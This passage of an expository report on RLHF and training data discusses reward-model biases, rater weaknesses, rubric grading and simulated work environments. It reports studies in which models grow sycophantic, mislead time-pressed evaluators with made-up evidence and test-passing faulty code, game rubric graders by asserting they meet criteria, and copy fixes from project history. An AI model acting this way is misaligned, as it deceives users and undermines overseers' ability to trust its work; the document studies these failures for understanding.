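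These experiments measure how much a reward model differs from the judge that labelled its data, so they can't show what happens when the judge is wrong. A reward model that copied its raters perfectly would also copy their weaknesses, and hiring raters with better credentials removes only some of those weaknesses.

### Longer answers and favourite words

Length is the easiest of these habits to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using three sets of preference data. Answers got longer with all three sets. The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the gain in reward remained without the added length.

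They also repeated the training, replacing the reward model with a formula that gave the highest score to answers of a chosen length. OpenAI models, used in place of human judges, compared the answers after training with the starting model's answers.

| Data | Source of the preferences | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Reward gain left at equal length | Wins with normal reward | Wins with length reward |
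|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A rule about length did as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The judges' own liking for long answers may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, whereas answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

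Hiring experts would probably not remove this bias. The physicians in the CQA-Eval experiment seemed to share it when they rated whole answers, but not when they checked one sentence at a time.

Developers can correct for the bias toward longer answers, with some loss of performance. Rebalancing the WebGPT data so that long answers didn't win more often removed the link between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Rescaling the rewards during training worked better: the average answer fell from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. A direct penalty on length did worse on the RLCD conversations, where the shorter answers won only 44%. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, counts length and formatting among the biases that are easier to detect and fix.

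Word choice is a subtler case. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a small Llama model continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, using one version from before post-training and one from after it. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's output and 51.4 times in the later version's. The later version used 814 words significantly more than the earlier one, and used all but one of them more than the human authors had.

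To find out whether raters caused this, they recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. The recruits compared 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were alike in length and content, but one contained many of the favoured words and the other few. Recruits chose the one with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Under the rule given earlier, with β = 0.1, that preference would multiply the odds of the model producing such an abstract rather than a plainer one by 2.6.

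The result supports the idea that raters contribute to the habit, but it isn't conclusive. Almost half the ratings had to be discarded because people failed attention checks or answered too fast. In pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people preferred the other version, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with chatbots. The two Llama versions also differ in more than preference training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) is similarly inconclusive. It is probably right to blame human feedback for chatbots' frequent use of sentences of the form "not X but Y", but it acknowledges that its measurements can't establish the cause.

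Juzek and Ward leave open whether the raters' age or dialect matters, or whether anyone skimming an unfamiliar text would take certain words as a sign of quality. If skimming is the cause, medical researchers reading abstracts in their own field should be less susceptible, but nobody has tested this. A developer could also count words across thousands of outputs, which is cheaper than hiring researchers and catches repetition that individual raters can't see.

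### Confident answers and the penalty for "I don't know"

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer the same requests in different tones, from cautious to authoritative, without telling the crowdworkers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers tended to miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than the ordinary ones, although the cautious answers contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

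Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises quality scores, because better answers may naturally sound more assertive. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment known to have had extensive RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. This suggests that RLHF may make models more assertive, but it is only one case.

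The "experts" in this comparison were three researchers with no special knowledge of the news stories, product descriptions and how-to guides they checked. Their advantage over the crowdworkers came from checking carefully and probably from having more time. A specialist would recognise some errors without looking anything up, but a specialist in a hurry, reading an authoritative-sounding paragraph just outside their field, is in much the same position as the crowdworkers.

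Automatic marking can favour confidence even more strongly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose one model answers the 60 questions it knows out of 100 and says "I don't know" to the rest. Another model knows the same 60, guesses at the other 40 and gets four right. The second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

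Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, which uses a language model as a marker, gave partial credit but might still score a fair answer containing an invented fact above an admission of uncertainty. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

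Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score this by answering:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so guessing raises the expected score only above the stated threshold. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. The honest model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser drops to 64 − 36 = 28. At 90%, each wrong answer loses nine points.

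The argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not the size of its effect, since nobody in the study trained one model under each marking scheme. Marking is also only part of the cause of false statements. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, appear so rarely in the pretraining text that a model can't learn them reliably. Human feedback has reduced other false statements, including common misconceptions. Still, hiring experts to write the answer key would not remove the incentive to guess. A physician may think that "I'm not sure, order a scan" is the best reply, but that judgment has no effect unless the marking scheme can give such a reply credit.

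### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots also tend to side with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that five assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

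To see whether raters had encouraged this, they took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model based on those features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, but so was truthfulness in the main analysis, and no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

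The researchers then showed crowdworkers, who had no internet access, two replies to each of 266 common misconceptions. One reply corrected the user with an explanation, and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the model scored the falsehood higher 95% of the time across the whole set.

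Subject knowledge or a search engine would help raters here, though a pharmacist could reject a popular myth about vitamins without looking it up. But Sharma and colleagues also found that human feedback isn't the only cause of sycophancy, because the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

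A newer analysis gives even less reason to blame the raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in about 42,000 interactions from three datasets. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of that difference came from cases where the user was right, and raters should prefer agreement in those cases.

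How the ratings were collected made a large difference. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In a dataset designed to study differences in values, paid annotators in five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Arena voters probably found it harder to penalise the agreeable answer because it took their own side.

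The same contractor often writes the prompt, the ideal answer and the rubric. A tax lawyer who asks a leading question may be as pleased as anyone when an answer confirms their theory. Lambert raises the possibility, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, that someone other than the prompt's author could judge the answers. This would be easy for single questions but impractical for long conversations, because the person talking needs to choose a reply before carrying on.

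Flattery became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it within four days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, Fortune, 2025).

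The update added a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The votes came from ordinary users rather than hired raters, but they have the same weakness as raters' labels, because people press the button before finding out whether the advice was any good. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

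Before the release, some of OpenAI's experienced testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. They had spent a long time with the model, unlike a rater who compares two answers. Automatic tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, so OpenAI released the model. It later called that the wrong decision and promised to let such doubts block a release even when test results are good.

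By 2026 sycophancy had decreased in some settings but had not gone away. Anthropic's automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, rising to 25% on relationships and 38% on spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). *SycoBench-600* (2026) tested whether seven assistants accepted correct suggestions and resisted wrong ones, and found large differences between them. Some assistants changed their answers readily but were poor at distinguishing correct suggestions from wrong ones, so training a model to be stubborn would not solve the problem.

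Such figures are hard to compare because researchers define sycophancy differently. Google's Gemini ranked most sycophantic on one test and least on another. Some of the remaining pressure towards sycophancy also comes from the prompt rather than from training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

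### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

All these effects could be harmless if evaluators still recognised wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot.

In their reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a coding model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers could check the models' work automatically in both tasks, because the reading questions had settled answers and the programming problems had an average of about 34 unit tests each.

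The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model that learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. For programming there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

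They then hired 35 people on Upwork for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten computing students for the programming task. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
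|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who relied on their approval would have concluded that the models had improved. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. The problem was also widespread, as between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the setup.

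The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and then supported the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the evaluator agreed with it because of economic statistics it had made up. After RLHF, the coding model wrote programs that were hard to follow but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the pre-RLHF model's more readable program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

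Better-qualified evaluators might not have resisted either. Wen and colleagues did not vary skill or time, but the reading task suggests that the evaluators mainly lacked time. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so even a professor of literature could not have finished it in the three minutes they had. The official answers came from small panels of people who had no time limit.

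Giving the people who supply the training data more time wasn't enough by itself. The reward model trained on untimed judgments produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors. Those judgments were of arguments by people and GPT-4, so the reward model probably hadn't learned to recognise misleading ones from the new model. When the researchers instead rewarded the models only for correct answers, accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

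Much professional work can't be checked this way when it is done, but some of it can be checked later. A developer could ask an accountant to judge a tax memo after the audit, or a physician to judge a diagnosis after the biopsy. This would be slow, and because a good decision can still turn out badly, it would take many cases to separate skill from luck. Rubrics are quicker, although models can exploit those too.

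The most direct remedy is to give raters the sources and enough time to read them, but this is expensive. For the price of one 15-minute reading, a developer could buy five 3-minute verdicts and take the majority. If every wrong answer is equally likely to fool an evaluator, a majority of five would approve about 33% of the reading model's wrong answers before it trained on the untimed judgments, which is fewer than a single evaluator would approve, but about 77% afterwards, which is more.

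## What changes when experts write rubrics and simulated jobs?

Raters can't check a long answer in three minutes. Rubrics let an expert spend several hours writing down what a grader should look for, but models learn to exploit both the rubric and the grader. Many of the tasks are also invented, so a model can become good at them without becoming equally good at the job.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

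The expert words each criterion so that an answer either meets it or doesn't, and gives faults negative weights. During training the grader marks every criterion for every answer, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer gets right:

reward = (weights of good points included + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever" and a paediatrician draws up the rubric below. The short answer includes the three most important points. The long answer includes every point in the rubric and adds that ibuprofen is safe from birth.

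| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how old the baby is | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Says a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent care | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises frequent feeds | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | No | Yes |
| Says when to check the baby again | 4 | No | Yes |
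| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No | No |

The short answer earns 28 of 40 points, including 8 for not recommending aspirin, for a reward of 0.70. The long answer earns 1.00. Its claim about ibuprofen is false, since doctors advise against the drug for the youngest babies, but it loses no points because no criterion mentions ibuprofen. Under the rule in the previous section, with β = 0.1, this gap of 0.30 would multiply the odds of the long answer over the short one by about 20.

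Meeting minor criteria can also make up for missing a major one. An answer that leaves out the urgent care but meets every other criterion scores 0.75, which is higher than the score of the short answer that got the urgent decision right.

### What rubric training gained

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, each with its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding common pitfalls 0.9. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

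For comparison, they trained the same model on overall scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. The rubric-trained model did up to 31% better on HealthBench, which grades answers against physicians' criteria, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has a fixed answer key, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy.

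The most successful version showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single score instead of adding up weights. General criteria applied to every prompt, such as whether the response was concise, worked worse than criteria written for each prompt. This somewhat supports paying people who know what a particular question requires.

A smaller experiment compared several uses of medical expertise on the same set of about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. Fine-tuning on expert answers scored 20.4%. Reinforcement learning scored 31.7% when the grader compared each attempt with a reference answer, and 34.8% when it used physicians' rubrics. Rubrics written by a model with access to reference answers did about as well. Physicians' rubrics were apparently more useful to the developer than physicians' answers, although reinforcement learning also had the benefit of many attempts per prompt.

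### Credit that the answer has not earned

GPT-4o-mini was a weak grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared it with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive grader. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they work at Scale AI. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, using one grader or the other. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics.

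A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers against the same rubrics to check the graders. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. They counted the credit as undeserved only if all three panel models rejected it. With the weak grader, the undeserved share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share probably rose because a model first learns the criteria it can actually meet, so the remaining ones are mostly those that only a lenient grader would count as met.

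Starting with a larger model didn't help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher marks from the panel, but their share of undeserved credit rose by about as much. On HealthBench, a further check on the medical models, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score less than halfway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its improvement.

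The panel could also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, the strong grader matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the panel marked as undeserved under the strong grader may have been fair. The weak grader matched the experts less well, and the share of its credit marked as undeserved grew so much that panel errors are unlikely to explain the increase.

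The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds of error, which the fever rubric can illustrate.

| Error | Share of cases | What it would look like in the fever example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36% | The answer lists two warning signs and the criterion requires three |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 35% | The answer discusses newborns, so the grader assumes it asked the baby's age |
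| Accepting the right topic instead of the right claim | 29% | The answer says fevers can be serious, without the age or the temperature |

The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, in almost the same proportions. An expert could prevent many errors of the first kind by splitting every compound criterion into single checks, but that also creates more small criteria that a model can satisfy instead of an important one.

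Sometimes the grader gives credit for content missing from the response. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

To test how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that had earned it, leaving only the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the two graders gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. Any required content that GPT-5.5 failed to delete would inflate the first two figures, but the graders'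 decisions clearly depended too little on whether the content was there.

Fan and Yoon also trained a model on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The model's training reward rose, but the scores it received from three stronger models fell. Having experts write the rubric evidently doesn't make up for a weak grader.

The crudest trick is for the model to say that it has met the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, asked a model to derive a formula in statistical physics. The model described the derivation instead of giving it, claimed that its answer was "at least 7000 words long" and wrote, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader, Qwen3-32B, gave the answer full marks.

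By the end of training, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of this model's answers to science questions. The researchers regraded the flagged answers using the same grader, with an instruction to give no credit for mere claims, and the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Before reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the model on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, which may have taught it to write about the criteria. They trained another copy by having the larger model guide it token by token through its own answers. Only 1.7% of that copy's answers contained such phrases, and regrading barely changed its score.

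### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

Better grading can't fix a rubric that omits something important. In their final test, Mahmoud and colleagues compared their medical model's answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

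On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had become nearly three times as long and contained more false claims, much like the long answer about the fever.

The rubrics had encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to whether it was correct or avoided a fault. A doctor can list the facts an answer should include, but not every false thing it might say. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided, at 76% and 23%, but the researchers saw the same pattern there.

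The judges without the rubric were also models, prompted to look for false claims and padding. Patients might have minded the length less. The researchers also trained only once in each setup, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal for the smaller Qwen3-4B. After rubric training, the model's score on ordinary HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 across the test, but its score on physicians' criteria for whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the test prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in text.

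To find out what raised or lowered the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless, high-risk test made almost no difference. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as rephrasing alone changed it.

Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not improve the score for getting the decision right, so length was more a symptom than a cause. That score did improve when the criteria were grouped. In a grouped rubric, a set of related criteria counts only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose the paediatrician puts the baby's age, the urgent care, the warning signs and the aspirin in one group and the other three criteria in a second. The score of the answer that leaves out urgent care then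 drops from 0.75 to 0.30, while the short answer stays at 0.70.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also attaches to each group a fault that cancels it, such as delaying urgent care. This brought the score for getting the decision right to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The reply about the fever was half as long and met both criteria.

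The damage seems to depend on the field. In creative writing and general conversation, judge models without a rubric preferred the rubric-trained model. In science, two judge models disagreed. In medicine, one wrong decision can outweigh a dozen correct details. Some legal work is probably similar, since thorough advice does little for a client who misses a filing deadline.

### Making a rubric harder to exploit

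Developers can require the grader to find evidence. Fan and Yoon had the grader give each criterion three scores: whether the answer meets it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. They counted only the lowest score. Together with several other changes, including revising vague criteria between rounds of training, this raised accuracy on a test of questions about medical research by 6 to 20 percentage points. For their final comparisons, Wang and colleagues made the grader quote the passage that earned the credit, then checked that the quotation appeared in the answer.

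In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. They scored all the answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric to keep the scores comparable. If three criteria all check for the same thing, dropping each half the time removes that check in only one step out of eight, so they also tried dropping similar criteria together, which helped a little more.

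When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with all the rubric criteria, its score from a stronger grader on a hard medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score on the same answers kept climbing, to 72%. Leaving out some criteria during training raised the late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It changed the peak much less, to 31.5% in medicine with half the criteria left out, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without leaving any out.

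Finding that moment usually requires a stronger grader, which cost 20 times as much per token in this experiment. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising at about the same point as the panel's scores.

The same measurements suggest that rubric training may mostly teach the medical model which facts a physician would expect it to mention. Before any training, the model scored 0.75 when it was given the rubric, higher than it ever scored without the rubric, however long it trained. Criteria often state the required fact, so the rubric gives away part of the answer, but the model may also have been able to produce many of these facts already.

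None of these remedies adds criteria that a rubric is missing. Someone still has to read the trained model's answers, notice new kinds of mistakes and write criteria for them, so rubrics go out of date much as preference labels do.

### Tasks written to make a model fail

The task affects what a model learns as much as the rubric does. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build RL environments. Several wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one.

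If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible. One founder checked for this by having another person attempt the task without seeing the answer. This check becomes more important as models improve. Suppose 5% of the tasks that experts write are impossible to pass because of a mistake, and the model fails 20% of the sound ones. If a project accepts only tasks the model fails, about one in five accepted tasks will be faulty. If the model improves and fails only 5% of the sound tasks, about half of the accepted tasks will be faulty, even though the experts make mistakes at the same rate.

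Stumpers also misrepresent a profession's work. A retail expert under pressure to defeat a chatbot may resort to an odd combination of conditions that she would never meet at work. Such tasks can still expose real weaknesses, but a developer who trains a model on little else may neglect the routine requests that take up most of a retail manager's week.

Quality control is a problem across the industry. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and checking their work is hard.

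### Cloned software and invented companies

A model learning office work needs software to practise on. It makes thousands of mistakes, so it can't practise on a real shop or a live customer database, and developers often buy copies of such software instead. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that environment companies hire overseas programmers to imitate sites such as DoorDash, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Contracted experts then design the tasks, write the expected solutions, and supply either a rubric or the details of an automatic check.

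A typical task in a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, is to find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list. In a copy of Excel, the model might have to turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. The grader compares the model's result with a correct one. Companies also combine several copies into one workplace, where a simulated colleague can message the model halfway through a coding task to ask for something different.

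Many copies are poor. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people tend to "vibe code a buggy website", which means having an AI tool write it without much checking. The researcher said this has produced many useless environments. A model trained on a faulty copy may learn to work around faults that the real program doesn't have.

Models also find ways to cheat in these environments. In a coding environment, a model can look through the project's later history and copy the fix a human programmer made. Interviewees said the most important quality in an environment was resistance to this kind of reward hacking, and one founder said achieving it took "many many iterations."

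Legal and financial work needs documents as well as software. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes how lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins started one environment by writing up a scenario from a project they had worked on. They then outlined a complete data room, the shared folder of documents behind a deal, down to individual emails and file sizes. Mercor produces similar collections by having experts act out jobs at role-played companies instead of planning every document.

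Programmers' ordinary work can be turned into training tasks with much less invention. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project that started with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept 21,336 in which at least one test failed before the change and passed afterwards. Each is a real task with an automatic check attached. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a solution is well designed, but a lawyer's old files contain no comparable check, so somebody has to write a rubric for them.

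### What an invented job leaves out

Someone who invents a data room usually chooses its files with the task in mind, so the files are likely to contain what the task requires and to be reasonably consistent with one another. In a real company, a good part of the work is discovering that a spreadsheet is out of date or that the client wants something other than what they asked for. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock holding company for training AI agents, says in Futurism's *Whale Fall* that testing models accurately requires the "noise" of real workplaces. This is plausible, though Ansari has a commercial interest in the claim.

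An invented task also begins with a clear assignment and ends when the grader gives a score. In real work, a manager often has to notice a problem before anyone assigns it, and a contract may not be tested until the parties have a dispute years later. The reward in an invented job reflects an expert's prediction of what would work, and that prediction is never tested.

Real records preserve more of the process. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a news report by 财联社, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, a Slack conversation contains the engineers' discussion of possible causes, an email gives the solution, and GitHub holds the code change. Together these records include the wrong guesses as well as the fix. An expert writing up the case from memory would probably leave out most of those guesses.

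### Buying records of real work

Developers have started to collect such material from contractors. OpenAI and Handshake have asked contractors to upload work from past or current jobs, according to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that the companies want both the original request and the finished file, and that OpenAI provides a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help remove private information. In a separate public invitation, *Contribute to real-world knowledge work*, OpenAI seeks people with at least five years in a knowledge-work job.

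A finished file with its original request is more realistic than an invented task, but it lacks the discussion that took place between the two. The file often belongs to an employer or a client, so contractors have to judge for themselves what they may share, and careful ones may hold back their most interesting cases.

Buying a whole company's records avoids some of these problems. In the summer of 2026, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal data of Warmly, a start-up that had just announced its sale to HubSpot. The offer covered chat messages, code, documents and meeting transcripts, but Warmly's founder turned it down, 财联社 reports. Others have accepted such offers. Asset Hub, a service that sells the data of start-ups that are closing, has handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).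 Brokers also approach companies still in business. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes pitches with proposed fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million.

In the largest known purchase, Google agreed to pay $10 million for the records of Spirit Airlines, which had gone bankrupt. Mercor was the next-highest bidder at $7.5 million. The deal covers about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, at less than two cents a message, as well as audits, presentations and project documents (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*).

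The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds but withdrew its objection after Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. An independent assessor will also check that the remaining data doesn't identify anyone. A judge approved the sale in November 2026 (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, 2026).

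These protections may make the data less useful. Experts quoted in Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* questioned how much value would remain if the seller removed too much personal information. A message saying that somebody approved a payment is of little use for training if a reader can't tell whether that person had the authority to approve it. Consistent pseudonyms would preserve some of this information. The safety and disciplinary records are a greater loss for training, because they would have shown which decisions the airline came to regard as mistakes.

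To turn an archive into a training task, someone also has to choose a point in the records, give the model only the files that existed at that time, and decide how to score what it does next. Surge AI buys company data to build environments this way. Nick Heiner, who leads this work, cares more about varied, detailed conversations than about the number of sources, so he may value a good set of Slack messages above a duller company's entire correspondence. Newsroom America notes that no company has published a test of whether training on real records works better than the alternatives.

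Rewarding a model for doing what the employees did would be risky, especially since so many of the archives come from businesses that failed. Experts would still have to judge which decisions were good. But unlike with an invented company, they could check later records in the same archive to see what happened, such as whether a new crew schedule led to cancelled flights.

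## Can models take over the raters' work?

No company could pay experts to judge every decision in an archive of 500 million chat messages, so developers want models to do it. Models already supply most of the labels for some kinds of training data. Their judgments agree well with experts' judgments on many criteria but poorly on a few, which often include safety and whether an answer leaves out something important.

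A developer can have a model choose between answers in place of a rater, point out errors to a rater, or write the rubric. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace the human or model judge.

### Written principles in place of preference labels

In 2022 Anthropic introduced AI feedback, in which a model makes judgments in place of a person, under the name constitutional AI. The researchers wanted to make a model harmless without having people label harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles, then had the model answer provocative requests, criticise each answer against one of the principles and rewrite it. They fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. For the reinforcement learning step, a model picked the better of two answers according to a principle, and its choices replaced raters' preference labels on harmlessness. People still supplied the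 labels for helpfulness.

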